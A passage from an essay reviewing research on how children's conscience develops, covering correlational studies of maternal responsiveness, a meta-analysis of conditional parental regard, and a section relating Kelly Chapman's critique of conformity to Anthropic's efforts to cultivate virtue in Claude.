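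All these studies are correlational. An easy-going baby may make it easier for her mother to be responsive and may later find it easier to follow rules. A mother and child also share genes, which could make both of them cooperative regardless of how the mother treats the child. Controlling for the child's earlier conscience reduces the problem of temperament but does not remove the problem of shared genes. A study of adopted children, or one that randomly assigned some parents to training in responsiveness, would provide better evidence.

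The samples were also narrow. In the 2001 study, the families had volunteered through advertisements, both parents lived at home, and 97 per cent of the mothers were white. Some effects appeared only in certain groups. *Committed compliance, moral self, and internalization* (Kochanska, 2002) tested whether willing obedience leads children to see themselves as good, and whether this self-image then guides their conduct. The data from 74 children supported the idea only for boys, and only for obeying prohibitions. *Early relational origins of Theory of Mind* (Kochanska, Bendel‐Stenzel and colleagues, 2024) includes fathers, but it concerns children's understanding of other minds, not their conscience.

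### Affection with conditions

If being loved helps children become good, parents who make their love depend on good behaviour may be weakening that effect. Psychologists call this practice parental conditional regard. It includes showing a child more affection than usual when she behaves well and less when she does not. The second is love withdrawal, which Hoffman distinguished from explaining to a child the harm she has done.

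Praising a child's conduct is different from making love depend on it. A mother who says "that was kind" approves of an act, and her daughter may feel just as loved on a day when she has not been kind. The child's own understanding is what matters, so researchers ask children rather than parents. A mother may be sure that her love is unconditional while her daughter believes she has to earn it.

In *The Emotional Costs of Parents' Conditional Regard* (2004), Assor, Roth and Deci asked 110 university students whether their parents' affection had depended on how they behaved in four areas: helping others, controlling their emotions, schoolwork and sport. The students also reported how often they now did what their parents had wanted, and whether they did it freely or out of inner pressure.

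Conditional affection correlated only slightly with how often students helped others, at 0.16 for mothers and 0.15 for fathers, and the second figure could have been due to chance. It correlated much more strongly, at 0.53 for mothers and 0.38 for fathers, with inner pressure, the feeling of being compelled to be overly sensitive to other people's needs. It had practically no correlation with students' feeling that they chose to help. Students whose mothers had used it also resented their mothers more, and their opinion of themselves rose and fell more sharply.

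Assor and his co-authors call this introjection, taking in a rule without accepting its value as one's own. When they controlled for inner pressure, the association reversed, and students whose parents' affection was more conditional helped others less. The researchers suggest that conditional affection adds pressure to help while weakening any other reason for helping. This is plausible, but such a reversal can also be a statistical artefact, and the students reported everything themselves, including how helpful they were.

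Introjected conduct fits the definition of internalisation used so far, since the standard guides the person when nobody is watching. Internalisation therefore cannot be the whole of moral formation. Guy Roth (2008), in *Perceived Parental Conditional Regard and Autonomy Support*, found that students who remembered conditional regard tended to help in a self-oriented way. Those whose parents had supported their autonomy, for example by listening to their point of view, had more fully accepted the value of helping and were more oriented towards the person they helped. A girl raised with conditional regard might share the truck every time while thinking about whether she is a good girl and hardly about the boy.

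The newest meta-analysis of conditional regard, Haines and Schutte's *Parental conditional regard* (2022), supports the general pattern. It combined 31 samples with 11,404 participants, mostly adolescents and young adults, and compared parents who gave extra affection for good behaviour with parents who withdrew affection for bad behaviour.

| Correlation with | Giving extra affection | Withdrawing affection |
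|---|---|---|
| Inner pressure to do as parents wish | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Self-esteem that depends on success | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| Symptoms of depression | 0.07 | 0.40 |
| Closeness to parents, friends or partners | −0.22 | −0.27 |

Giving extra affection is the gentler method and had no reliable link with depression, but it was more strongly linked than withdrawing affection to the feeling of having to obey. Haines and Schutte suggest that children find the extra affection somewhat supportive and so absorb their parents' expectations, whereas withdrawal makes them resentful and less willing to try.

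The correlations are modest, and there is little evidence on moral behaviour. Conditional regard for helping and consideration had the strongest link with inner pressure of any area, a correlation of 0.40, but that figure comes from only two groups of students, totalling 243 people. The link between this conditional regard and poorer relationships could have been due to chance. Making affection depend on kindness may therefore do less harm than making it depend on school marks, although it still makes kindness feel compulsory.

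Haines and Schutte also warn that a child's depression may lead her parents to make their affection conditional, rather than result from it, that genes may affect both, and that adults may misremember their childhoods. A depressed student might well remember her parents as colder than they were. Assor and his colleagues partly avoided the problem of memory in another study, of 124 mothers and their daughters at university. Mothers who said their own parents had made affection depend on schoolwork tended to have daughters who said the same of their mothers. The mothers seem to have repeated a method that was associated with lower self-esteem in their own lives, though genes or family culture might also explain the repetition.

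Conditional affection may also teach a child to see other people as rivals. In a family where children have to earn love, a brother's success can look like a threat to his sister's share. When it does, she has a motive to hope he behaves badly as well as to behave well herself. In *They always disfavor me!*, Steffgen, Otterpohl and colleagues (2025) conclude that conditional regard damages relationships between teenage siblings, because they compete more and feel that their parents favour the other child.

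### Conformity in the name of love

Kelly Chapman's (2026) essay *Manufacturing Virtue*, published in *The Point* in October, describes a similar experience in the strict Christian sect she grew up in. The sect officially taught that God saves people through grace, which nobody can earn. In practice, members also had to look meek, which for her meant long skirts, long hair and the right words, or they might not be saved. The sect called this love, but Chapman calls it conformity and says it taught her how to act like a good Christian but not necessarily how to be one.

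Her argument rests on Paul's claim in 1 Corinthians that good deeds mean nothing without love. She says Christians can love in this way because God first loved them, though they had done nothing to deserve it. It follows that nobody can produce such love on demand, recognise it from behaviour alone, or guarantee it by habituation. When a community wants a result from virtue, it starts to measure virtue by that result, as when modest dress took the place of humility in her sect.

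Chapman makes the same criticism of Anthropic, the developer of the AI model Claude. Anthropic has consulted religious leaders about the moral development of AI. Its co-founder Chris Olah told an audience at the Vatican that "these are not questions a lab can answer", AP reported in *To make AI morally good, tech companies turn to religion* (2026). The company also trains Claude with a document it calls a constitution, which expresses the hope that Claude will be "a good, wise, and virtuous agent". Chapman objects that Anthropic wants virtue for the sake of alignment, which she defines as getting AI to do what people want, and that "safe and sterile behavior" will replace care. She leaves aside whether a machine could be moral.

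Unlike Chapman's sect, which had hidden rules, Anthropic has published its rules and its reasons. *Claude's new constitution* (January 2026) explains that the company was replacing a list of standalone principles with reasons for acting in certain ways, while keeping firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases. Giving reasons to a model, as to a child, invites more than obedience. But it does not answer Chapman's main objection, since a parent can explain every rule and still love a child only when the child obeys.

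Anthropic also tells Claude that it should generally prioritise not undermining appropriate human oversight over being ethical when the two conflict, because current models may be mistaken or have flawed values. Chapman could take this as proof that virtue comes second. It also shows that the company agrees with her that good behaviour in training does not prove good character.

The essay's evidence about moral formation is one person's testimony, and its account of where love comes from will persuade mainly those who share her faith. She does not claim that wanting good results is wrong, and she accepts that Christians try to cultivate virtue in their children. Her life also suggests that conformity need not last. She writes that her upbringing trained her to notice showy piety, and she eventually used that skill to see through the sect and leave.

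### Two readings of the evidence

If responsive, unconditional love helps children develop a conscience, it might do so in either of two ways, and a defender of the reward account could accept one of them.

Love may be a separate source of moral formation. The girl's parents love her, she comes to love them, and she begins to care about what happens to them and then to other people, without anyone having to reward her for it. The direct link between the early bond and later guilt fits this reading, and so does research on empathy. In a study described in the review *The evolved nest, oxytocin functioning, and prosocial development*, mothers' responsiveness to their babies at ten months predicted that the children would show more concern for others, and less distress on their own account, at 18 months. The review suggests that closeness releases the hormone oxytocin, which promotes empathy,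 but it infers this mechanism from other findings.

Alternatively, love may make feedback more effective, because a smile from someone the girl loves may be worth more to her. If her mother's smile is worth 1 and a stranger's is worth 0.2, her mother's smiles can raise the value of sharing well above 0.3, the value of keeping the truck, but the stranger's never can. This explanation fits the finding that the bond improved conduct partly through the child's enjoyment of her mother's company.

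She may also trust her mother's smile more. A child whose mother responds to her reliably has good reason to think her mother's smiles are responses to what she did. In the earlier model of feedback as a message, three mild smiles raised the probability that sharing is correct from 0.5 to 0.95. If the girl thinks half of an adult's smiles have nothing to do with what she did, the same three smiles raise it only to about 0.80.

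The version about trust is more convincing than the version about stronger rewards. If love mainly made approval more rewarding, toddlers should help more when a parent is watching, but Warneken and Tomasello found that they did not. Conditional regard is also hard to explain by stronger rewards alone, because it makes a lot depend on each act, yet the students who had experienced it were only slightly more helpful. On either version, the reward account has to rely on something other than shaping, because the love that makes the feedback effective does not depend on what the child does.

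The existing studies don't show which of the two readings is right. The link with guilt is called "direct" only because it did not pass through the three steps the researchers measured, and they did not measure how much the child trusted her mother's approval.

A better study would vary love and feedback independently. Researchers could randomly assign families with one-year-olds to four groups. One group of parents would get help responding to their children during meals, baths and play. A second would learn to praise and correct turn-taking consistently. A third would get both kinds of training, and a fourth neither. Two years later, the researchers would leave each child alone with a chance to cheat on turns. They would also test something that hardly any three-year-old has been praised or blamed for, such as whether she points out the mistake when an adult gives her too many stickers.

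If love only makes feedback more effective, the training in responsiveness should help mainly with turn-taking, and mainly in families that also learned to praise and correct it. If love is a separate source, the training should also make children more honest about the stickers, even in families that did not learn to give better feedback. Random assignment would control for shared genes. The researchers would still have to record the families at home, because parents who become more responsive will probably also change how they praise and scold.

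Families with bad standards would provide another test. If love only makes feedback more effective, a boy raised by affectionate thieves should learn to steal more readily than a boy raised by cold ones. If love is also a separate source of concern for others, the first boy may still learn to steal, but he should be more troubled than the second when he sees his victim cry.
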